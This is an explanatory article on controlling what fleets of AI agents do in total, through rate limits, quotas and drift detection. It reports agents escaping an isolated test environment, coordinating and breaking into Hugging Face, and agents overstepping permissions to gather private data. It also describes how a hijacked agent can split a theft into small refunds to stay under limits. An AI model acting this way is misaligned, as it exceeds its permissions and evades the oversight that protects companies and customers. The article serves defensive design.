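# Rate limits, drift detection and daily quotas for AI agents

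## What is cumulative agent behaviour, and why do checks on single actions miss it?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that carries out a task by calling tools repeatedly and choosing its own next step. A tool call is one request to a program that reads or changes something outside the model, for example to query a database, send an email or make a payment. Cumulative agent behaviour is the total effect of many such calls over a period. Calls that each look harmless can add up to a harmful total. One refund to a customer is routine, but ten thousand refunds in a night could ruin a small shop. Rate limits, drift detection and daily quotas are controls on cumulative behaviour.

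### A company with 200 support agents

Suppose a company gives each of 200 employees a support agent that can read customer records, send emails and issue refunds. On a normal day, each agent issues 4 refunds averaging $30. The company's fleet, meaning all the agents it operates, therefore issues 800 refunds a day, worth $24,000.

Sessions and runs are units of activity smaller than the fleet. A session is one continuous interaction between a user and an agent, with its own context (the text the model works from). An employee who opens a chat in the morning and closes it at lunch has had one session. A run is all the work that goes into one task, including work by sub-agents (further agents that the first one starts) and other processes. If the employee asks the agent to settle every open complaint about a faulty kettle, all the work on that request is one run, which may continue after she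 closes the chat.

Exposure is the largest number of actions, or the largest loss, that a set of limits allows in a given period. It is a worst case and can be far higher than a normal day's total. Suppose the company's only safeguard is a rule in the refund tool that refuses any single refund above $100, and an agent needs ten seconds to issue a refund. Working around the clock, 200 agents could issue 1,728,000 refunds in a day. The exposure is then $172.8 million, about 7,200 times the normal payout.

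The same number of actions can lead to very different losses, as with 800 emails and 800 refunds. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes measuring irreversible exposure, which is the loss that remains over a set period after the company has recovered, revoked or compensated for whatever it can. Because the outcome of an action is uncertain, the measure uses a high quantile of the possible losses, such as the amount that the loss has a 95% chance of staying under. A draft order that someone later cancels creates far less irreversible exposure than a signed contract for the same sum.

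### Why a rule without memory cannot bound a total

A check on single actions looks at one proposed tool call and either allows or refuses it. Suppose a company wants to pay out no more than $30,000 in refunds a day. The check should allow an agent's proposed $30 refund at nine in the morning, when the day's total is zero, and refuse the same proposal late in the afternoon, when the total is $29,980. But its input is the same both times, so it returns the same verdict. It can allow $30 refunds always or never, and neither setting keeps the total within $30,000 while letting the day's ordinary work through.

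Tightening the cap on each refund does not solve this problem. If each refund is capped at *c*, a day with *n* refunds can total up to *n* × *c*, and the cap does not limit *n*. With the usual 800 refunds, a cap of $37.50 would keep the total within $30,000, but it would also block many ordinary refunds, since the average is already $30. On a day with 8,000 refunds, the same cap would allow $300,000. Mohammadi points out that a gate on each purchase call has no access to the running total, so it cannot deny the purchase that takes the fleet over its limit.

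A check on a single action has no memory of earlier ones, but some newer policy systems do. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine in which a policy tests the whole sequence of tool calls and their results, so that what an agent may do next depends on what it has already done and read. In one example, the agent must first list the past week's transactions, and may then send money only to a sender, and for an amount, that appears in the list. The paper concedes that in general no policy allows only the appropriate sequences, because some judgements, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, are hard to specify exactly. Such a policy can also miss totals across agents, because each sequence covers only one task. Each of the 200 support agents could match every refund to a real transaction, and the fleet's total would still not appear in any agent's history.

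*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, found that blocking unsafe individual actions does not automatically make a task end safely. It cites measurements in which models found other unsafe paths after a system had blocked the direct one. This is only indirect evidence about cumulative behaviour, because it concerns how a single task ends and involves no running total. In both cases, though, a check that judges one call at a time can miss harm that comes from the sequence of calls.

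Having a person approve each refund is also a check on single actions. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) include approval fatigue in their catalogue of threats in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. When requests pile up, reviewers approve them without inspection, and an attacker can time a dangerous call for a busy period. They built the catalogue through threat modelling with generative AI and expert review, so it shows what could go wrong but gives little idea of how often it does. Even an attentive approver at the refund company would miss the overall pattern, because each employee would approve about 4 refunds a day and see none of the other 796.

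### Four sources of a harmful total

The simplest cause is a fault, either a loop or a retry that never stops. For example, the refund program pays the customer but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent receives an error message and tries again. At one ordinary $30 refund every ten seconds, a single agent pays out $10,800 an hour and passes the fleet's normal daily total in under two and a quarter hours.

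A hijacked agent follows an outsider's instructions. One common cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as a customer's email, and the model acts on them as though they came from its user. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the attacker can then use powerful tools without exploiting a flaw in their code. The agent's credentials are valid, and it may have permission to make each call. If single actions are capped, the attacker can stay under the cap by splitting one large action into many small ones, such as stealing $9,000 through 300 refunds of $30. Totals matter for data too. Support agents read customer records all day, so one more read isn't suspicious, but 50,000 reads may amount to a copy of the customer database.

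An employee who misuses the agent doesn't need to trick it. Suppose she adds 10 refunds a day to friends' accounts. Her agent's daily count rises from 4 to 14, a large change for that agent, but the fleet's count rises only from 800 to 810, which would not draw attention. Over 20 working days the loss comes to $6,000. A more careful thief would divide the refunds among several accounts so that no single count moved much.

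Many agents can also react to the same event, even when none of them is faulty or dishonest. If a courier loses a day's parcels, each agent might issue 20 refunds instead of its usual 4, and the fleet would pay out 4,000 refunds, or $120,000, five times the usual amount. This source is hard to control because the company may really owe some or all of that money. Mohammadi gives the example of fifty purchasing agents that all buy when one supplier's price jumps. In simulations of this case, checks on each purchase never kept the fleet within its risk limit. The shared event can also be an attack, since one injected instruction may reach many agents.

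The four differ in speed and in where they can be detected. A retry fault is fast and concentrated in one agent. Misuse may be slow and detectable only by comparison with that user's usual behaviour. During a shared event, each agent's behaviour may look reasonable on its own.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks when agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and an internal research model drove most of the activity.

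The figures for its scale come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to work at OpenAI alongside a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on test tasks and meant each to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them made contact through an improvised message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and between July 8 and July 13 the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

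These totals depend on what is counted. Agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them, so the board's record holds about 1.2 million entries for those 70,000 messages and files. The figures are also estimates, because METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warns that they made errors. OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026 gives no count of agents.

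Of the four sources, the incident comes closest to many agents reacting to the same event. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 22% of test tasks that no model had ever solved, so a large share of the participants faced the same difficulty. METR found that, of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. The incident also slightly resembles hijacking, though no outsider was involved. Agents on the board received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR thinks they may have taken these as instructions.

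Some actions in this case were wrong in themselves, including the first step of breaking into another company's systems. OpenAI offers customers a review model that examines individual tool calls needing elevated permissions, and it reports from preliminary experiments that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. The coordination was harder to catch by checking single actions, because posting a message took only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install software packages, and a single post gave no indication that a thousand other agents were doing the same.

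OpenAI mentions no rate limit or quota on the agents' actions in its technical report. Each agent had a budget for its own work, in some cases large enough for many days, but a per-agent budget does not limit the combined activity of tens of thousands of agents. Monitoring raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. The July 5 alert has the clearest connection to aggregate activity. Sustained high-volume activity by agents had made an internal service unavailable late on July 4, and responders then found that agents had compromised the service. They put fixes in place, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

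The changes OpenAI lists include volumetric detection (monitoring the amount of traffic) on approved network connections, a common minimum of monitoring across its research systems, and tools for halting evaluations quickly. METR had agreed with OpenAI not to assess how effective the safeguards were, and the rate limits it mentions in describing its methods applied to the investigators' own use of OpenAI's models.

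None of this shows that a cap on actions would have prevented the breach. OpenAI believes, in hindsight, that a different control would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. That control is the current version of a monitor that examines the models' written reasoning along with their actions.

### Three controls on the total

A rate limit caps the number of actions per unit of time and frees up again as time passes. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, keeps a similar count and raises a risk score at ten calls to one tool within five seconds. Drift detection flags a user's activity when it departs from that user's usual pattern, for instance by comparing the frequency and timing of tool calls with earlier sessions. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*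 (2026) tests this approach as a way to catch account takeovers. A daily quota caps what all the agents in a fleet may do in a day, combined.

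## How does a rate limit work, and how much does it let through?

A rate limiter keeps a record of recent actions and checks it before allowing the next one, unlike a check that considers each action on its own. Common designs record different things, so they differ in how many actions they let through in quick succession.

### Fixed and sliding windows

A fixed-window limiter divides time into equal periods, such as clock hours, and counts the actions in the current period. When the count reaches the limit, the limiter refuses further actions until the next period begins and the count returns to zero.

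This design can let through twice the limit in a short time around the boundary between two periods. Suppose the company lets each support agent issue 60 refunds an hour. An agent stuck in a retry loop starts issuing a refund every ten seconds at 9:50 and reaches its limit by 10:00. The count then resets to zero, and the agent issues 60 more by 10:10. That makes 120 refunds in 20 minutes, although neither clock hour contains more than 60. At one refund per second, the same 120 could go through in two minutes. The fault matters less over longer periods. The 24 hours from 9:50 touch 25 clock hours, so up to 1,500 refunds can go through, only 60 more than the 1,440 expected from 24 hours at 60 an hour.

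A sliding window fixes this fault. The limiter stores the time of every action it allows. When a new request arrives, it deletes the entries that are an hour old or more, counts the rest, and allows the request if there are fewer than 60. No one-hour period can contain more than 60 refunds, whenever it starts. An agent can still issue all 60 in ten minutes, but it must then wait 50 minutes for the oldest entry to expire.

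The limiter has to store the times of up to 60 refunds for each agent. This takes little space for 200 agents but a lot for a service with millions of users. A common shortcut stores only two counts, one for the current clock hour and one for the previous hour, and assumes that the previous hour's actions were spread evenly. At 10:15, three quarters of the previous hour still lies within the last 60 minutes, so the limiter adds three quarters of that hour's count to the refunds since 10:00. This prevents a sudden second burst, but if the previous hour's actions were bunched near its end, the total over 60 minutes can still come close to double the limit. For example, if the agent issued its 60 refunds between 9:50 and 10:00, the shortcut lets through about one more a minute from then on, and by 10:50 the agent has made 110 refunds in an hour.

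### The token bucket and its bound

Each agent has a token bucket that holds up to *b* tokens. Each token is permission for one action and is unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model reads. New tokens arrive at a fixed rate *r*, and any that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. Each action uses one token and cannot go ahead if the bucket is empty. The capacity *b* therefore limits how many actions the agent can take at once after a quiet period, while *r* limits the rate it can sustain afterwards.

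A short argument gives the largest number of actions that can pass. Take any period of length *T*. At its start the bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and at most *rT* more arrive before it ends. Every action spends one token and the bucket cannot go below zero, so the number of actions *n* satisfies:

*n* ≤ *b* + *rT*

An agent reaches this bound if its bucket is full at the start and it spends each new token as soon as it arrives. The bound holds for any period, so the agent has no boundary to exploit. Network engineers use the same formula for data. Under the rules in *Tspecs and Flowspecs*, part of a programming manual, a sender declares that it will send no more than *r* × *T* + *b* bytes in any period of *T* seconds.

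### The leaky bucket

A leaky bucket limit treats each action as a fixed amount of water poured into a bucket that leaks at a constant rate, and it blocks any action that would make the bucket overflow. With matching settings, it allows exactly the same actions as a token bucket, since the water level corresponds to the number of missing tokens. Engineers also use the name "leaky bucket" for a queue that releases actions one at a time at a fixed pace. This queue permits no bursts, so an agent with five refunds to make would issue one and then wait the full interval before each of the others.

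The generic cell rate algorithm gets the effect of a leaky bucket without simulating the leak. Telecommunications bodies specified it for Asynchronous Transfer Mode, a network technology that sends data in small cells of equal size. The algorithm stores only one time for each agent, which is when its next action would be due at an even pace. For a rate *r*, that pace is one action every 1/*r*, and the limiter allows an action up to (*b* − 1)/*r* early.

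With a capacity of five and one new token every ten minutes, the tolerance is 40 minutes. An agent that has been idle starts work at 9:00. Each refund moves its due time forward by ten minutes, so after five refunds in the first minute the due time is 9:50. A sixth refund at 9:01 would be 49 minutes early, so the limiter refuses it and leaves the due time unchanged. At 9:10 the same refund is exactly 40 minutes early, and the limiter allows it. If the agent then issues no refunds until the afternoon, the limiter calculates the next due time from the first afternoon refund, so the agent still gets a burst of only five.

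### What the limit lets through in a day

Suppose the company gives each of its 200 agents a token bucket that holds *b* = 5 tokens and gains one every ten minutes. In the first hour of a retry fault, an agent can issue at most 5 + 6 = 11 refunds, compared with 360 without the limit. Without the limit, that agent would exceed the fleet's normal daily total in a little over two hours. With it, the agent would need about five and a half days, and somebody will probably have looked at the accounts by then.

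The total is much less comfortable over a full day. A day has 144 ten-minute intervals, so one agent can issue 5 + 144 = 149 refunds. The fleet can issue 29,800, about 37 times the normal number. At the average size of $30, those refunds total $894,000. If every refund were at the $100 cap, the exposure would be $2.98 million. That is a 58-fold reduction from the $172.8 million possible without the limit, but it is still 124 times an ordinary day's payout.

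The refill rate accounts for 28,800 of the 29,800 refunds, and the initial bursts for the other 1,000. The company chose the rate so that an employee with a run of complaints could settle six in an hour. The limiter permits that pace for all 200 agents at once, every hour of the day.

The company could slow the refill to four tokens a day. With a capacity of four, the worst case then falls to 8 refunds per agent, or 1,600 for the fleet, worth $48,000 at the average size. But an agent with ten justified complaints one morning could settle only four of them before waiting six hours for the next token, even if the other 199 buckets were full. A rate limit loose enough for busy hours limits bursts but still allows a high daily total, so a fleet also needs a daily quota.

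The same gap lets through harm that builds slowly or has a cause many agents share. The employee who adds ten refunds a day for her friends can stay within her agent's limit. After the courier loses a day's parcels, each agent can issue five of its 20 refunds immediately and the other 15 over the next two and a half hours, so the company still pays out the full amount that day.

### Weighted limits and concurrency caps

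A limit that counts actions treats a $5 refund and a $100 refund as equal. A weighted limit gives each action a weight, such as the dollar amount of a refund. Token buckets in networks often do this by removing one token for each byte in a packet (a small unit of data). The same formula then bounds the total weight of the actions instead of their number.

For refunds, the natural token is a dollar. A bucket that holds $150 and gains $30 every ten minutes has the same average pace as before, and an agent can pay out at most $150 + $4,320 = $4,470 in 24 hours. The maximum for the fleet is $894,000, regardless of the size of the refunds. Under the unweighted limit, an attacker could more than triple that total by making every refund $100. Splitting a large payment into small ones also no longer helps, because together they use as many tokens as the original payment.

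Weights create two problems. An action that needs more tokens than the bucket can hold can never pass, so the bucket must be able to hold enough for the largest action the company wants to allow. Very small actions can also use almost no tokens. A thousand refunds of one cent would use only ten dollars' worth of tokens, yet the company might have to pay a bank fee and send an email for each one. *Tspecs and Flowspecs* handles the equivalent problem by counting any packet below a minimum size as that size. The company could likewise count every refund as at least $1.

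Other tools have no obvious unit. An email to 500 people could use 500 tokens, but the company would have to decide how many emails equal one refund. Mohammadi's irreversible exposure would be a sensible basis for the weights, but someone would first have to estimate it for each kind of action.

A concurrency cap limits how many actions can be in progress at once. This helps when someone orders a halt, because it limits how many actions are already under way. Its effect on totals depends on how long each action takes. If a whole fleet is capped at ten refunds in progress and each takes ten seconds, one refund finishes every second on average, which allows 86,400 a day. If a faster payment system cuts the time to one second, the same cap allows 864,000. A company that relied on a concurrency cap to contain losses would therefore raise its daily limit whenever it made refunds faster.

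### Refusing the excess or delaying it

When an action exceeds the limit, the limiter can refuse it or hold it until a token is available. Engineers call dropping the excess "policing" and delaying it "shaping", according to *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook. The chapter also describes marking, which lets a packet through with a label showing that it broke the limit, and later equipment may give it lower priority. Refusing and marking are simpler to build than delaying, which requires somewhere to store the waiting actions and a procedure for sending them later.

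A short delay harms an innocent user less than a refusal does. If the limiter holds a customer's legitimate refund for ten minutes, the customer still gets the money. A refusal leaves the refund unpaid, and the agent may try again or look for another way to issue it.

But a delay alone only postpones the payments without reducing the total. If a faulty program submits a refund request every ten seconds for eight hours overnight, without waiting for answers, it submits 2,880 requests. The bucket releases 53 of them in that time, and the other 2,827 wait in the queue. Unless someone empties the queue, the limiter will keep paying them out for almost 20 days after an engineer fixes the program. A delaying limiter therefore needs a maximum queue length and a way to cancel waiting requests. The queue's length can also help reveal a fault, because ordinary work rarely builds up a long queue.

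### From network traffic to the virus throttle

Network engineers developed these algorithms to control load. In 1986 the computer scientist Jonathan Turner described a leaky bucket as a counter for each user of a connection. The counter rises whenever the user sends a packet and falls at regular intervals, and the network discards packets once the counter passes a threshold. Such a limit protects a network from overload, regardless of the traffic's purpose.

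Researchers later began using limits to contain harmful behaviour. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, by Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Somayaji and Forrest, who slowed down misbehaving programs by delaying their requests to the operating system. Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard Labs, extended it to network connections in *Throttling Viruses* (2002). He started from the observation that an infected computer tries to reach as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, whereas a healthy one makes new connections slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. He tested a limit on connections to new machines against web browsing data and reported that it could slow and halt a virus without affecting normal traffic.

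Twycross and Williamson (2003) built a working throttle in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*. Their program kept a list of up to five recently contacted machines and let connections to those through without delay. Once the list was full, a connection to any other machine waited in a queue, from which the program released one destination each second. If the queue reached 100, the program blocked all further connections.

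A worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) that tries *s* new machines a second adds *s* connections to the queue each second, while one leaves. The queue therefore grows by *s* − 1 a second and reaches 100, the length at which the worm is stopped, after about 100/(*s* − 1) seconds. The Hewlett-Packard team's measurements with a harmless test worm, published in Virus Bulletin (2003), fit this closely.

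| New connections tried per second | Calculated stopping time | Measured stopping time | Connections made before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 s | 106.1 s | 104 |
| 5 | 25 s | 26.5 s | 25 |
| 10 | 11.1 s | 11.2 s | 11 |
| 20 | 5.3 s | 5.4 s | 5 |

The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, after one connection. Slower worms reached more machines before being stopped, and a worm that contacts one new machine a second or less never fills the queue. The team acknowledged in Virus Bulletin that slow viruses could pass through without delay, and left them to other defences.

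The team also tested the throttle on three ordinary users for two months. About 98% of more than 80,000 connections went through without delay, the longest delay was five seconds, and the users noticed nothing. Three users is a very small sample, but the queue never grew beyond five, far below the cut-off of 100. The team expected the throttle to work poorly for some machines, such as web crawlers, which normally contact many new machines.

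The throttle worked much less well when only some machines had it. On an isolated network of 16 computers, the Nimda worm infected every machine in about 20 minutes when none had the throttle, and did not spread when all of them did. Throttling half the machines did not slow the infection. With three quarters throttled, Twycross and Williamson found that about half the machines were infected after 20 minutes and some were still clean after 70, but in the Virus Bulletin account all 16 were infected within an hour. The test was a hard one because Nimda concentrates on nearby machines, but it showed how much damage a few machines without throttles could do.

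Balthrop and colleagues estimated that Nimda made 400 new connections a second. They calculated that a limit of one a second would slow it by a factor of 400, so a spread that took a day would take over a year, long enough for people to write and install a fix. They suggested rate limits for any attack or chain of failures that moves faster than people can respond, but throttling works only if harmful traffic differs significantly from normal traffic.

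A support agent stuck in a retry loop meets that condition because it issues more refunds in a minute than it normally issues in a day. A hijacked agent may not meet it, because an attacker who has split a theft into 300 ordinary refunds can space them ten minutes apart, stay within the token bucket's limit, and finish in just over two days.

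## Should a limit count by tool, session, task or user?

How much a limit allows depends on both its number and its scope, which can be one tool, one session, one run, one user or the whole fleet. Suppose the company sets a limit of 12 refunds a day. If the limit applies to each session, an employee who opens five sessions can issue 60 refunds. If it applies to each user, she can issue 12. If it applies to the refund tool as a whole, all 200 employees share the 12 refunds and use them up within the first ten minutes of an ordinary day.

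A company will usually need several scopes at once, because each one misses something that another catches.

| Scope | What it catches | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Too much of one dangerous action | The same effect achieved with another tool | A judgement of how dangerous each tool is |
| Session | A loop or a hijacking within one conversation | Activity spread over several sessions | A clear start and end to each session |
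| Run | A task that grows through retries and sub-agents | Many small tasks that add up | One identifier on every call, including sub-agents' calls |
| User | Misuse spread over sessions and tasks | Activity spread over several accounts | Reliable identity |

When several limits apply, an action goes ahead only if it is within every limit. With limits of 10 refunds per session and 12 per user per day, an employee can issue at most 12 refunds a day, however many sessions she opens.

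### Separate limits for reads, writes and irreversible actions

Suppose a support agent reads 50 customer records a day and issues 4 refunds. A single daily limit on all its tool calls would have to allow at least 54 calls, and all 54 could be refunds. Separate limits of 100 reads and 12 refunds leave room for busy days but cap refunds at 12, however few records the agent reads.

How low each limit should be depends on what the company can undo. If an agent enters the wrong address for a customer, someone can correct it, so a fairly generous limit on such writes does little harm. A payment or a sent email may be impossible to recall, so these need the lowest limits. Reads change nothing in the company's systems, but nobody can recall customer data once it has left the company, so reads need their own limit. It should be higher than the others because ordinary work involves so many reads.

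Agents may also read too much when nobody has attacked them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could complete within their permissions, but that offered a tempting shortcut outside them. In one example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email also searched private customer history and a manager's mailbox. The more capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting data they had no permission to use. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so these rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. A read limit would not have prevented most of these cases, since each involved only a few extra calls, but it would cap how much an agent could collect in a day.

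A count attached to one tool misses actions taken through another tool that does the same job. An agent that has reached its refund limit might still be able to issue store credit. *ClawSentry* addresses a related problem, in which agents retry something it has already blocked. It translates each call into the capability it uses and the target it affects, so it can detect when a shell command and a built-in tool would have the same effect. A company could similarly count refunds and store credit together.

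### Session limits and ClawSentry's default rules

A session limit suits harm that arises within one conversation. If an agent reads an email containing malicious instructions, those instructions stay in that session's context, and a new session starts without them. But a new session also resets the count. With a limit of 10 refunds per session, an employee who opens ten sessions can issue 100 refunds. Software that restarts an agent after a crash may also reset the count by accident while the fault is still occurring.

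ClawSentry counts how often an agent calls its tools within a session. Its default rules give a frequency score as follows.

| Calls in one session | Period | Frequency score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more to the same tool | 5 seconds | 2 |
| 20 or more to the same tool | 60 seconds | At least 1 |
| 60 or more to all tools together | 60 seconds | At least 1 |

The frequency score from these rules feeds into an overall risk score, which helps decide whether a call needs closer review. The rules do not refuse calls themselves. In the high-security settings the developers used for their benchmarks, the frequency score has a weight of 0.25, so ten rapid calls add 0.5. That is exactly the threshold for medium risk and well below the 1.2 needed for high risk, so a burst matters mainly when the calls are also dangerous in some other way.

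ClawSentry also classes tools by danger as read-only, limited-write, system-interaction or high-danger. It normally rates a plain read of an ordinary workspace file as low risk before calculating the overall score, so even very rapid reading of such files would not raise an alarm.

The defaults would miss the refund company's retry loop. One refund every ten seconds is six calls a minute, less than a third of the number needed to trigger the second rule. Operators can change all of these thresholds, and refunds would need much lower counts over much longer periods. ClawSentry's published component tests removed two other parts of the system, so they don't measure how much the frequency rules contribute to its results.

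### Run limits and TokenOps

A run limit covers all the work done on a task, wherever it happens. If an employee asks her agent to settle every complaint about a faulty kettle, and the agent starts five sub-agents, all their refunds should count towards one total. This works only if every call carries the same run identifier, because a sub-agent that starts under a new identifier also gets a new allowance.

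Microsoft described a system of this kind, TokenOps, in August 2026. It limits the money a run spends on model calls, which providers charge for by the token. Each call costs its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens times the output price, and the cost of a run is the sum over all its calls. The number of calls is roughly the number of sequential steps times the number of parallel sub-agents. Four sub-agents that take ten steps each make 40 calls, so a run can be expensive even if no single call looks expensive.

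Many products set budgets for a project, a user or an API key, which is the credential a program uses to call a model. Several runs may share a key, and a single run may use more than one, so a key's total cannot show which run is overspending. Microsoft acknowledges that a team budget in LiteLLM, one such product, can stop a loop as long as every call uses that team's key.

The developers got the run budget wrong at first. Their test system had a research agent that searched the web and a summariser that wrote up the findings, each in its own process. The two shared a run identifier and a $2 budget, but each process kept its own count in memory, starting from zero, so the run could cost $4. Every local check and all the tests passed. The same fault in the kettle task would turn a limit of 20 refunds into 100, or 120 if the main agent issued refunds too.

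The solution was a single ledger that both agents read and update, so it already includes the research agent's spending when the summariser starts. Before each call, TokenOps can calculate the call's maximum cost and refuse the call if that exceeds the remaining budget.

TokenOps can still allow some overspending under its default settings. Checking the shared ledger before every call requires a trip across the network, so by default TokenOps reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call. Two agents working at the same time could therefore overspend by the amount that neither has yet reported. A stricter setting avoids this but makes calls slower.

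TokenOps has ten policies, only one of which caps total spending. Another checks the next call's maximum cost, and a third switches to a cheaper model or a shorter prompt when spending passes about 80% of the budget. Two deal with loops, one by capping the number of calls and the other by detecting when an agent keeps getting the same result from the same action. The remaining five cancel repetitive output, correct faulty tool calls, trim prompts that are close to the model's maximum length, store oversized tool results outside the prompt, and cap the number of calls in progress. All ten are fixed rules. Microsoft keeps language models out of these decisions so that a model cannot influence whether it is stopped.

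TokenOps tries to steer a run before halting it, because halting a legitimate run causes the outage the limit is meant to prevent. In one test, the developers gave a research agent search results with the text cut off and the prices hidden, so it kept searching. As spending neared the cap, TokenOps moved the agent to a cheaper model and told it to answer with the information it had. TokenOps then shortened the next reply to fit the remaining budget, and halted the run at the cap. After a halt, it refuses every further call until an operator resumes the run.

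Steering is harder with refunds because they have no cheaper version. The closest equivalent would be to tell the agent to stop issuing refunds and pass the remaining complaints to the employee.

Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials based on two agent programs, browser-use and MetaGPT. The mean cost of a run was 78.9% lower than with no controls, falling from $0.068 to $0.014. The number of runs that finished under the cap rose from 18 (67%) to 26 (96%).

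This evidence is encouraging but weak. The developers were testing their own system on a small sample, and all the model calls in the comparison cost less than $2.50 in total. They did not compare it with a simpler control, such as a cap on the number of calls, which might have achieved much of the saving. A run can also finish under the cap and still give a wrong answer. Microsoft says TokenOps cannot judge whether an answer is right, and a cheaper model or a shorter prompt could make answers worse. The company has not yet measured how often the system halts a run that it should have left alone.

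### User limits and identity

A user limit counts actions across sessions and tasks. The employee who adds 10 refunds a day for her friends reaches a count of 14 whether she issues them in one session or seven.

Counting by user or agent works only if the system can reliably tell one from another. Five colleagues who share a login may exceed a limit meant for one person through honest work, while one person with five logins gets five allowances. Similarly, an agent that received a new identifier at every restart would also get a new count. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions before they take effect and requires each agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same across requests. In Fernandez's tests with up to five agents, each could make two transfers before the system sent the next one to a person, so the total grew in proportion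 to the number of agents. At that rate, 200 agents could make 400 transfers before the system sent each agent's next one to a person.

In *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the software security organisation OWASP also recommends that developers set user quotas and rate limits and reject inputs above a reasonable size. According to SC Media, the guidance also calls for monitoring an application's use of computing resources, and the dangers of unbounded consumption include outages, unexpected bills and the exposure of intellectual property.

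These measures mainly protect the model service from overuse and may do little to limit what agents do with their tools. If an employee asks her agent to settle every open complaint, that one short request could lead to hundreds of refunds. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* comes closer to addressing this problem. Its own recommendations for the same risk include session limits, blocks on runaway agents, and human approval for high-cost actions.

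### What happens when a check has a memory

Fernandez's specification, first published in March 2026, includes experiments on what changes when a check can use past actions. The system gives each request a risk score. It approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person, and denies those that score 70 or higher.

In the main experiment, one agent made 500 identical money transfers, each with a basic score of 35. Without memory, the system approved all 500. With memory, it added 15 points to the score once the agent had made three matching requests within five minutes, and another 20 once it had made more than ten requests within a minute.

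| Requests | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 35 | Approved |
| 3 to 10 | 50 | Sent to a person |
| 11 to 13 | 70 or more | Denied |
| 14 to 500 | Not needed | Blocked by a cooldown after three denials |

Only 2 of the 500 transfers therefore went ahead without a person's involvement. Fernandez was testing his own system, and the 500 approvals without memory were certain in advance. The memory need not be part of the checking program. When Fernandez supplied a running count to Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy program with no memory of its own, it also began to deny requests at the threshold.

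The other half depends on the settings and the timing. Fernandez gave all 500 requests the same timestamp, so no earlier request became too old to count. An agent that made two transfers every five minutes would stay at a score of 35 indefinitely and could make 576 transfers in a day. The experiment also included no legitimate bursts. A company paying 500 suppliers at the end of the month might produce a similar pattern, and Fernandez advises operators to match the threshold for repeated requests to the bursts their legitimate agents produce.

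Memory also introduced the opposite fault, in which harmless work counted against an unrelated action. A transfer from a sensitive account normally scored 50, so the system sent it to a person for review. In another experiment, the agent first read public data 11 times, and the system approved every read. When the agent then requested the same transfer, it scored 70 and the system denied it. The rule that added the 20 points counted all the agent's requests together, so the reads had used up the agent's allowance.

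Fernandez fixed this by giving each combination of agent, type of action and resource its own count. With this change, the transfer after the 11 reads scored 50 again, while 11 repeated requests for the same thing still led to a denial.

But narrower counts leave no limit on the total across different resources. In a separate test of ten requests, the system denied the fourth and all later requests when all ten were identical. When each request named a slightly different account, it sent all ten to a person and denied none. This is a serious gap for refunds, because the resource would naturally be the customer's account. An agent that issued one refund to each of 300 customers would have 300 separate counts of one.

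In Fernandez's system, some of the recorded history applies to the whole agent. Three denials within ten minutes block everything the agent does for five minutes, including harmless reads, and add 15 points to every request for the next 24 hours. An hour after a simulated hijacking, low-risk tools worked normally again, but an administrative action that had earlier been sent to a person was still being denied. This may be sensible after an attack, but an agent denied three times because of an honest mistake would face the same restrictions.

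The refund company can avoid both faults by counting all of an agent's refunds together, whichever customers receive them, and counting the agent's reads separately. Fifty reads then cannot block a refund, and a theft of $9,000 spread across 300 customers shows up in a single total.

### Setting the number from legitimate use

A limit should be high enough that ordinary work rarely reaches it, so an average is a poor guide. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, examined 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent in a simulated environment. The median run made 20 tool calls, so a limit of 20 would have cut short nearly half the runs. To set a better limit, an operator needs to know how long the longest legitimate runs are.

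Percentiles of past use can supply a daily limit. Suppose the company looks back over 50 working days. Its 200 agents have produced 10,000 agent-days, one for each agent on each day. The agent issued 12 refunds or fewer on 99% of those agent-days, and 20 or fewer on 99.9%. The company could set its daily limit at either 12 or 20.

| Daily limit per agent | Agent-days above the limit | Most the fleet could issue in a day | Value at $30 each |
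|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100, or two a day | 2,400 refunds | $72,000 |
| 20 | 10, or one a week | 4,000 refunds | $120,000 |

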